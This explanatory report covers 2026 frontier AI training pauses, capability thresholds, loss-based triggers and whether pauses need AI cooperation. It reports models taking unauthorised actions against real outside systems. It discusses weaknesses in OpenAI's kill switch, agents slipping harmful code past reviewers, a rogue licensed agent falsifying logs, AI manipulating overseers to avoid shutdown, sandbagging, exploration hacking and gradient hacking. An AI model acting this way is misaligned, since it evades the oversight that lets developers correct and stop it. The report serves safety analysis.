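Anthropic had paused some training by 1 September. In August, it had published a 186-page risk report and maintained that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Anthropic paused some AI training because its models had reached real systems outside cybersecurity tests in three cases, which it found by reviewing more than 141,000 test records. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the models were deliberately run without their normal cyber safeguards, and in one case an outside company had set up the test environment incorrectly. Two affected companies learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them.

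Anthropic froze the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments and paused training it considered non-essential. Its product teams stopped developing new features, and about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Existing products continued to run. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, so this part of the halt had an unusually concrete end point. The reported criteria cover security but not whether the models had become less likely to take unauthorised actions.

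Staff pressure may also have contributed to the summer's pauses. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way of slowing frontier development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result of the letter. The letter's influence is hard to separate from that of the incidents, because the incidents had prompted the letter.

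Anthropic announced further delays on 30 November, but news reports differed on what it had delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) referred to release in its headline but to training in its text. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) combined the delays to public release and employee use into one six-week delay.

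All these reports came from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). The essay describes three separate delays, and the six-week figure applies only to the delay in training.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. The delay is ongoing, and Anthropic will extend it if its progress by January is unsatisfactory. Its existing models remain in use, and it is moving more than 100 additional technical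 staff to alignment, security and safeguards work.

The release delay has a different cause. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. The pause has delayed some launches and will last until the classifiers improve, but Amodei gave no date.

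In the remaining delay, Anthropic postponed full internal use of one frontier model, allowing only limited use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls. Amodei did not name the model or say how long the delay lasted.

Amodei gave security and alignment as the reasons for the training delay and presented it as a voluntary choice, so a capability threshold does not appear to have triggered it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that Anthropic had announced only weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Both of the company's remaining promises to delay depend on that threshold. Capability still contributed indirectly, particularly to the release delay, because more capable models need better classifiers.

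### Did incidents bring the wider halts?

The table groups the stops by the reason each developer gave. "Observed behaviour" means a model had done something unwanted, and "inadequate safeguards" means the developer considered its protections too weak without pointing to a particular incident.

| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Ability | Nothing | None |
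| OpenAI's long-running model, before 20 July 2026 | Observed behaviour | Internal use of one model | Not published |
| OpenAI's research clusters, July | Observed behaviour | Frontier model runs that could execute code or use internet tools | Lifted piece by piece |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer | Observed behaviour | Training of the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
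| OpenAI's largest planned run, until 28 August | Observed behaviour and ability | One large run | At least ten days |
| Astra, from 7 August | Ability | Work below the new security standard | Lifted piece by piece, with release after 27 days |
| Anthropic's training, summer | Observed behaviour | Non-essential training and new product features | Not published |
| OpenAI's latest models, from 20 September | Observed behaviour | Training, evaluation and use with tools | 11 days |
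| GPT-6.1 Astra, from 28 September | Observed behaviour | Release of one model | Not published |
| Anthropic's new models, autumn | Inadequate safeguards | General release | Until classifiers improve |
| One Anthropic model, 2026 | Inadequate safeguards | Full internal use | Not published |
| Anthropic's next generation, from November | Inadequate safeguards | Pretraining | At least six weeks |

One reading of these cases is that developers halted work only partially after findings about ability alone, and more widely after incidents. OpenAI's record supports this reading, since its two broadest halts, in July and September, each followed an incident and covered many models or kinds of work. The halt that followed its finding about Astra applied to one model and exempted any work that was already secure enough.

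The difference may arise because a finding about ability concerns a particular model, so the developer can restrict only that model. An incident reveals a weakness in an environment that several models may share, and until engineers know how far the weakness extends, they have reason to stop everything that runs there. In July, OpenAI chose which work to halt based on what the work could do, such as execute code, rather than which model was involved.

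Several incidents led only to narrow stops, though. OpenAI withdrew only the long-running model after it misbehaved, and Anthropic stopped only part of its training after three intrusions into real systems. Anthropic then delayed the pretraining of a whole generation of models, although no incident had prompted it. That delay will last at least six weeks, while the September pause, the broadest stop, lasted 11 days.

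The Astra case also doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because OpenAI made its finding only weeks after the Hugging Face incident, when it was already rebuilding its research environments. Some of the controls it imposed on Astra were part of that work. OpenAI might have halted less if it had seen the same test results without a recent incident. Both companies had passed earlier thresholds without stopping, which supports this possibility.

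The known cases are probably also skewed toward stops that followed incidents. A developer whose model breaks into another company's systems has to tell that company, and the news is likely to spread, but a developer can keep a model from its staff for a few weeks without telling anyone. Anthropic's delay of full internal deployment became public in a couple of sentences of an essay about legislation. Other delays like it may have gone unreported, which would make incidents look like a more important cause of stopping than they are.

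A better explanation for all these cases is that developers stopped when they believed their safeguards were inadequate, though they came to believe this for different reasons. Astra's test results raised the standard its safeguards had to meet. The incidents showed that existing safeguards were worse than the developers had thought. Anthropic's November delays came from its own assessment of its unfinished work. Claude Opus 4's safeguards were ready, so the finding about its abilities did not lead to a pause.

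What triggered each pause matters for the claim that pauses protect against flaws nobody has found. OpenAI imposed its broadest halts, in July and September, after someone noticed that a model had misbehaved, so they were ordinary correction on a large scale. Only the Astra restrictions and Anthropic's autumn delays began without a known incident in the model concerned. OpenAI continued some of its work on Astra throughout, and Anthropic set its own standard for when its delays will end.

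## How can a developer tell that a threshold has been reached?

OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. To determine this, its staff had to make two conditions in a policy testable.

### From the wording of a policy to a decision

A developer starts with a threat scenario. The conditions OpenAI applied to Astra describe two, and a model that meets either one is Critical. In the first, the model finds and exploits zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many hardened critical systems without human help. In the second, given only a broad goal, the model plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

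The most direct test would be to attack real critical systems, but nobody can do that responsibly, so testers use proxy tasks. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model has to write attacks for known flaws. A high score doesn't establish the Critical level because the benchmark doesn't require finding new flaws, though a very low score would have been fair evidence that Astra hadn't reached it. The 20 newer flaws in OpenAI's own test were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. While working on them, Astra found two zero-days and used them in an attack, which is closer to the wording of the threshold than any score on known flaws.

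The results also depend on how testers elicit the model's capabilities. OpenAI reported what Astra could do under Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive security work, rather than in the default version for customers. This was the right choice, because a model that refuses to attack a browser may still be capable of it. Testers must also decide which tools the model gets, how many attempts it may make and how much text it may write while working.

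Experts then have to judge how far the proxy results carry over to the real threat. In the expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a web page. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. These results come from one browser and one operating system, but the threshold concerns many critical systems, so OpenAI's experts had to infer how Astra would perform against the others. The inference is reasonable, since browsers and operating systems are among the most carefully defended software, but another company could ask for more evidence.

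### The burden of proof

OpenAI announced the restrictions based on preliminary results, 25 days before it concluded that Astra met the threshold.

If a developer acts only on proof that a model has a dangerous ability, every unfinished or ambiguous test is a reason to continue, and the burden of proof falls on the people who are worried. A "cannot rule out" standard moves that burden to the people who want to continue, who have to show that the model lacks the ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts put the chance that a model is Critical at 30 percent. On the same evidence, a company that stops only when the ability is more likely than not would continue, while one that continues only when the chance is below 5 percent would stop.

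If a developer must pause unless it can rule out an ability, poor tests will make it pause too early. This means more false alarms, but it also gives the company a reason to build better tests. If the standard instead required proof of the ability, poor tests would never produce a pause. A developer can still rule out an ability too easily by testing with little effort, and the company itself usually judges how much effort is enough.

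### How large a buffer?

Developers can't test a model continuously, so it may cross a threshold between two tests. To allow for this, Anthropic's first policy required tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute. The tests were meant to trigger a warning while the model was still a sixfold rise in effective compute short of the dangerous level.

The buffer between the alarm and the threshold has to be larger than the gap between tests. Suppose the threshold is at 600 units of effective compute, a sixfold buffer puts the alarm at 100, and staff test after every fourfold increase. A model just passes at 99 units. Staff next test it at 396 units, where the alarm goes off. The model is still below the threshold, with room for a further rise of about 1.5-fold. With a threefold buffer, the alarm would be at 200. A model could pass at 199 and next be tested at 796, well past the threshold.

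The time these multiples represent depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows *g*-fold each year, a *k*-fold rise takes 12 × ln(*k*) / ln(*g*) months. Anthropic's current policy gives ninefold growth as an example of a normal year and 81-fold growth as an example of a year in which progress doubles.

| Growth per year | Fourfold rise (between tests) | Sixfold rise (the buffer) | 1.5-fold rise (what remains in the worst case) |
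|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 1.1 months |

The last column shows how long a developer would have to finish its safeguards after a late alarm if it wanted to avoid pausing. At the faster rate, it would have about five weeks. By comparison, Anthropic's current delay in pretraining will last at least six weeks.

Anthropic's later policies have no fixed buffer of this kind. The company now says it leaves such details open because it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. A sixfold buffer requires that sort of knowledge, since staff have to know roughly where the danger lies on the scale of effective compute, and ability has to rise fairly predictably along the scale. However, dropping the buffer makes the policy harder for outsiders to check, because they can tell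 whether a company kept to a number more easily than whether it exercised good judgement.

### What to measure

Developers could base a trigger on four kinds of measurement, which differ in how early they produce a result and in what they leave out.

| Trigger | When the developer knows the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before the run begins | It misses better algorithms |
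| Pretraining loss | Before reinforcement learning begins | It misses later training, and developers can distort it |
| Task tests | When the model can attempt the tasks | Results depend on elicitation and the model's effort, and scores reach a ceiling |
| Observed rate of AI progress | After several models | It comes late, and its causes are hard to separate |

Training computation is the easiest indicator to measure, and a model can't change it by underperforming on purpose, but it has become a poor guide to ability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic Makes a Rare Disclosure of Its Loss Curves, Revealing Three Generations of Powerful Internal Models"), from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable available. California and New York both use 10^26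 operations to define a frontier model in their AI safety laws. A pause triggered at that number would have missed most of the models it was meant for. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for a legal threshold ten times lower, which would cover more models now but would also become outdated as algorithms improve.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that does account for better algorithms. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text and use the results to inform shared safety standards.

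Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Staff test these predictions by giving the model text it hasn't seen and recording the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*) over these tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss. At a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22 and the perplexity is 1.25.

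OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but nobody knows which ones. The losses at which models become capable of mathematics, hacking or weapons advice are also unknown, so a developer has to set a limit on loss without knowing exactly what it will prevent.

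Loss still has advantages as a trigger. It summarises broad ability in one number, and it can keep improving after a model has reached full marks on an exam. It may give warning of abilities that nobody has written a test for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model might learn to game its scores.

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but gave three objections to using it as a limit.

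The simplest objection is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with ability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
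| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The same problem arises with Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which all had a loss of 0.279 (measured on different data from OpenAI's) while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. This seems to be a decisive objection to using loss alone. Pachocki had already acknowledged this problem and proposed limits that combine loss with other measurements.

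Kaplan also objected that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. They could change how they finish pretraining, or train the model towards a slightly different goal, without hurting the final product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost almost nothing, whereas a company that wanted a low score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on text that contains a Z, because it would give that text zero probability. Auditors would spot this at once. They could find subtler tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little further to recover hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues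 concede that some cases would be unclear, such as when a company changes its training goal for good technical reasons.

The remaining objection is that developers who couldn't improve pretraining under a limit would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of environments, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to earn points by bad means. As evidence, Kaplan compared four Claude models that had gone through the same batch of later training. Scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

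This evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison varies the strength of pretraining, while the claim is about the amount of reinforcement learning. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being evaluated, as Kaplan acknowledged, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognised the test. But models with lower loss can also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan answers that the models used as monitors will improve too, but nobody has shown that they will improve fast enough.

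The two companies disagree less than it appears from their exchange. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, but would also score capabilities after training, test whether models can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think that even a simple limit on loss would be worth having if a reasonable third party applied it.

### Why did the loss fall faster in 2026?

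A trigger based on pretraining loss would have given little warning for most of the past four years and then a great deal at once. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for models released since 2022. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take OpenAI 2.7 years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

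General ability scores haven't sped up nearly as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR Proposes an Explanation for the Gap Between OpenAI's Perplexity and the Capability Measures") describes one hypothesis, which METR published in December with less review than its usual research. The hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use longer answers, which might explain why the break appears in one measure and not the others.

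It is also possible that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company could then have applied two years of ordinary research and unused computing power in a few months. The older figures fit this account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI has said that its sample of unseen text is small.

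The catch-up explanation is probably the simplest, and it implies that the fast decline could end soon. A company deciding how often to test can't count on that. If it had scheduled its tests using the 2022 to 2025 trend, it would have had about a seventh of the warning it expected.

### Measuring whether AI has sped up AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the main example of a trigger based on the rate of progress. A finding that models could replace the company's researchers is enough to cross it, and so is a finding that AI has dramatically accelerated progress.

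The evidence suggests that models have not yet reached the threshold of replacing researchers. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models do much better at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so a test made only of checkable tasks would exaggerate how much research they could take over.

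Dramatic acceleration is harder to assess. Anthropic has to find that the rate of progress has doubled or is expected to, and one of its baselines is the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing, has to be a plausible and substantial cause. Since the July 2026 revision, the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic warns against confusing doubled progress with doubled researcher productivity, because twice as much input doesn't necessarily yield twice as much progress. For example, researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments.

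METR tried to measure the acceleration from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. The best estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and the range extends well above and below it. Outsiders can do little to narrow that range. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

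People have read these findings differently. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who had not worked on the assessment, concluded in a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that the company had already crossed it. By the end of the month, Constantin was reporting that Anthropic had announced that it had crossed the threshold.

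The best objection is that something other than coding agents may have caused the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that was still active when METR's assessment came out, points to an earlier acceleration at OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were not yet good enough to explain that change. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from reasoning models later. The research group Epoch AI also found that progress at the frontier sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, around the time reasoning models were emerging.

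The July revision makes this disagreement important. If a new training method caused a single jump to a faster but steady pace, Anthropic hasn't crossed the threshold, even if the pace of progress has doubled. If AI is doing the research that makes the next AI better, the pace should keep rising, and the threshold applies. Staff will need to see several more models to tell these two cases apart with confidence, and a trigger that takes that long is of limited use. It helps that Anthropic can act on an expected doubling instead of waiting to observe one, but it would then be relying on a forecast.

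### Ordinary ways to miss a threshold

A model could hide that it has reached a threshold by deliberately underperforming on a task test. Developers can also miss a threshold when the model cooperates fully.

Tests become less informative as models approach the maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25 percent. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. Because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. Near that ceiling, a slightly better model and a vastly better one get almost the same result. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench likewise showed only the minimum the model could do. OpenAI needed new flaws and human experts to find out how much more it could do.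 Harder tests take time to write, and they may not be ready when the developer has to decide whether to pause.

Developers may also discover an ability only after a model has begun to use it. OpenAI's staff were already working with Astra when its test results caused alarm. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest model in internal use in November scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. If Anthropic tested for dangerous abilities only before a release, its staff would be using a considerably stronger model that nobody had checked. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The analysis informs outsiders, but staff can use the model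 for up to a month before it is published. Developers can reduce the problem by testing during training, which is also when pretraining loss is most useful.

A finished model can also become more capable without any change to its weights if someone gives it better software tools, finds a better way to prompt it or lets it work for longer. Anthropic's first policy called for new tests every three months partly for this reason. In the buffer example above, the model had room for a 1.5-fold rise in effective compute after a late alarm. Suppose that just before the alarm was due, at 390 units of effective compute, engineers had given the model a tool that improved it as much as doubling its effective compute would have. It would then perform like a model at 780 units, beyond the threshold of 600, before staff had run the test meant to warn them.

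## Does the pause depend on the AI not resisting?

If a developer pauses by not starting a training run, the pause needs no cooperation from the model that run would have produced. That model has no weights yet, so it can't underperform on a test, copy itself to another computer or argue with its makers.

Anthropic's current delay in pretraining is close to this ideal case, because pretraining is where a new model begins. The large run that OpenAI held back until 28 August is further from it, because that run was reinforcement learning, which continues the training of an existing model. OpenAI didn't need the model's consent to delay the run, but it still had to guard the model's weights and interpret its test results.

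Existing models also matter because they now help people carry out the pause. People have to measure and report what a model can do before work can stop, and then make sure the work does not resume.

### Six steps and what each needs from an AI

| Step | Who acts | How existing AI may take part | What the step needs from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure ability | Testers | It takes the tests, and may help write or grade them | Active support for a task test, nothing for a count of training computation |
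| Report the result | Testers and risk staff | It does some of the analysis | Active support from any AI that does the analysis |
| Decide | Executives, sometimes with a board | It drafts advice and summaries | Non-resistance, meaning no deception or pressure |
| Stop the jobs | Engineers and automatic systems | AI monitors raise alerts and can stop a job | Non-resistance from the running model, and active support from monitors that give the order |
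| Secure the weights | Security staff | It builds and tests defences | Non-resistance, and active support where AI runs the defences |
| Keep work stopped | Managers and engineers | Coding agents continue with other work | Non-resistance |

If a training run has not begun, the developer has no jobs to stop and only needs to secure the weights of models it already has. It still needs a reason to hold the run back. One possible reason is the amount of computing the run would use, which staff can calculate from the number of chips and the planned length of the run. If the developer instead relies on an existing model's score on a hacking test, the decision depends partly on how much of its ability that model used on the test.

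Active support from the AI matters most in the first two steps, when people are gathering evidence. People can see a model fighting a shutdown, but if it spoils the evidence, executives may never learn that they needed to decide whether to pause.

### How much of the work AI already does

In April 2026, Google said AI generated 75 percent of its new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers still had to approve the code. In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported Anthropic's figure for research and development. Leading research sounds more independent than writing code for an engineer to approve, but each company used its own measure, so the figures are not comparable.

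Neither figure measures how much influence AI has over a pause, which depends on what the code is for. An agent that writes a feature for a mail program has no such influence, but one that works on the software for scheduling training jobs, recording test scores or granting access to weights could interfere with several of the six steps.

Human review makes such interference harder. Suppose a misaligned agent tried to insert ten harmful changes into this software, and reviewers had a 95 percent chance of catching each one. They would catch all ten only about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). But they would almost certainly catch at least one, and one deliberate fault should make them search for the others. An agent trying to stay hidden would do better to try once, with a 5 percent chance of success. The 95 percent figure may be optimistic, because reviewers may read the code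 less carefully when AI writes three quarters of it than they did when people wrote it all.

Risk reports raise a similar problem. Anthropic warns that once AI can automate research, it might do much of the analysis behind them and also be skilled at obscuring evidence. It recommends that developers then examine whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including suspicious behaviour by the company's own models.

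A developer can avoid circularity when using AI to check AI by making the checker a different model. The checker could be an older model, which is probably less able to deceive but may also miss more. The pause would then need active help from the checker and less help from the model under suspicion.

The same shift is under way in security. OpenAI wrote in August that it expected models to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models. If that happens, keeping the weights safe during a pause will depend on AI systems doing that work well and on the paused model not moving its own weights.

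### OpenAI's central stop system

With good engineering, stopping a job can require little obedience from the model. OpenAI had reason to improve this step after September, when one of its kill switches reportedly failed. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system with the 35-second limit, which the company now uses to track and stop research jobs.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) ("OpenAI Deploys 'Control Room' Control System"), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how a research job is stopped. The job has to request each new piece of work from the model. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. A cache in the permission check causes the delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying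 to eliminate.

The computers stop running the model for that job, so it receives no instruction that it could disobey. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until the service returns. An attack that only disabled Control Room would therefore block the attacker's requests too.

This design handles crude interference better than subtle interference. Refusing by default helps when the system detects a problem, but it might not help if an agent quietly altered the records so that a terminated job still looked permitted. Stopping a model's output also may not stop a program the model has already launched on another machine. A stopped job could also be restarted under a new job number, so keeping the work stopped depends on who is allowed to start jobs. If coding agents can schedule jobs, the developer has to withdraw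 that permission too.

The 35 seconds begin only after the decision to stop the job. Under the August rules, the alert and the staff's check of it could each take 30 minutes, which would make the 35 seconds about 1 percent of the total time.

OpenAI has since shortened the wait through automation. Its monitoring models inspect the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and 凤凰网 reports that they can pause a job directly. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 adds in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) ("OpenAI Publishes Safety Measures for AI in Development in Three Stages") that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. These stops are faster because no person has to approve them, but they depend on the monitoring models working. If a monitor fails, people can still order a stop themselves, but they would act later and might have no warning that a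 stop is needed.

A capability-triggered pause rarely needs this much speed. OpenAI spent several days evaluating Astra before restricting it, so another half a minute would have made no difference. The system's ability to keep refusing a job for weeks is more useful for such a pause. The system already covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. Public products run on separate infrastructure, which has its own way to withdraw a model.

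### Internal models and outside copies

A model in wide internal use is harder to pause than one that exists only as a plan, because it may have access to code, accounts and internal messages, and employees may depend on it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes increasingly drastic ways to stop an AI that has escaped its operators' control. The first is monitoring, followed by cutting network connections and revoking credentials, then shutting down the model, then shutting down the whole data centre, then forcing network companies to disconnect the site, and finally cutting its electricity.

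Each step can fail for a different reason. Revoking credentials, for example, works only on credentials that people know about, and Colgan and colleagues note that agents have already acquired and used some that their operators did not know existed. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can shut down the model instead, which doesn't require a complete list of the accounts it can reach. Internal use is therefore manageable as long as every copy is on the company's hardware and somebody orders the shutdown.

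The people responsible for ordering a shutdown might not do so. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce them, or feed them false monitoring data so that nothing seems wrong. Several safeguards that look independent could then fail together, because the same system would be working against all of them. Even a model that is not a brilliant manipulator could delay a shutdown by adding to the reasons a company already has to keep it running, such as its engineers' daily reliance on it.

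A developer can't stop a model by shutting down its own copies if other copies run on infrastructure it doesn't control. Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that licenses the weights of a frontier model and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The original developer has no operational control over the resulting agent or the hardware that runs it. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates new credentials for itself and gives the company false logs. If the developer paused at this point, it would stop work on its next model but leave this agent running.

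A pause can fail even if the AI does not resist, because a customer may refuse to switch off a licensed copy and a thief will refuse to switch off a stolen one. If the AI also resists, the remaining options are poor. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to find. Backup generators can keep a data centre running after the grid connection is cut, as happened in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues concede that shutting it down is unlikely to work if the AI can move to new computers faster than people can find it and issue an order.

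A pause therefore depends least on the AI not resisting when it comes early. Holding back a training run delays the developer, but it avoids creating a model that might later have to be recovered from somebody else's computers. This is another reason to leave a buffer below the capability threshold. An early pause does not address copies of earlier models that are already outside the developer's control.

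### When can developers trust a test of ability?

If a task test triggers the pause, a model that can do the task could prevent it by deliberately failing the test. Nobody would then give the order to stop, however well the stop system works.

Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, examined what testers must assume about a model before they can rely on a test's results. Hubinger argued that testers could make capability tests, which measure whether a model could do something if it tried, fairly trustworthy by training the model on the task first, but that this method wouldn't work for alignment tests, which measure what the model would actually try to do.

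In the simplest test, which involves no such training, testers give the model questions or tasks and record its performance. They have to assume the model isn't gaming the test, since nothing penalises a wrong answer and a model that recognises a test can give any answer. Disguising the test may not help. Hubinger borrows an example from Paul Christiano in which a model watches for the factors of RSA-2048, a number nobody has managed to factor. Testers can't produce the factors, but the model could check them by multiplying. A model that assumed it was in a test until it saw something this hard to fake would be very difficult to fool. One reader fairly objected that recognising a test needn't always be easier than disguising one, but testers would need some reason to think they had the advantage.

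Testers can instead use reinforcement learning to train the model on the task. If the model is failing deliberately, training should weaken that habit because it rewards only success. But reinforcement learning can only reward what the model actually does, so if the model always avoids the successful action, training has nothing to strengthen. Hubinger calls this problem exploration hacking.

Suppose a model would succeed once in 100 attempts if it tried. Training it on 10,000 attempts would then produce about 100 successes to reward. If it deliberately limited itself to one success in ten million attempts, the same training would produce 0.001 successes on average. The testers would probably see no improvement after 10,000 attempts and conclude that the task was too hard for the model.

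Human demonstrations can get around this. Testers first train the model to imitate people doing the task, then use reinforcement learning to improve its performance. Even if people can demonstrate only easy versions of the task, the method can still work as long as the model can't tell which versions people could demonstrate. It would then risk exposing itself by failing a task it had also been directly trained to do.

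Training on demonstrations alone gives a model even less room to interfere, because the model doesn't choose which actions to explore. The remaining danger is gradient hacking, in which a model thinks in ways that change how training affects it. For example, it might commit to failing the task badly if it notices that its goals have changed. Changing its goals would then worsen its performance, so training would tend to leave them alone.

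Hubinger expected gradient hacking to be very difficult, since the model would have to predict how training would respond to changes in its own thinking. On this view, developers could probably trust tests based on demonstrations until models were well beyond human ability. But gradient hacking might be easy for a model that could edit its own weights or record its commitments in a database.

None of this solves the problem for alignment. Training a model to build a weapon helps testers learn whether it can build one, but not whether it would have tried without the training. They could train it to behave well instead, but a model with bad aims can learn to appear well-behaved. Hubinger concluded that alignment tests would eventually need to measure how well people understand a model's internal workings, and that nobody knew how to do this reliably. In 2023, Hubinger thought this could wait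 because most models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if they tried. That is harder to claim now, given the evidence of hacking ability that led OpenAI to restrict work on Astra.

### What later work changes

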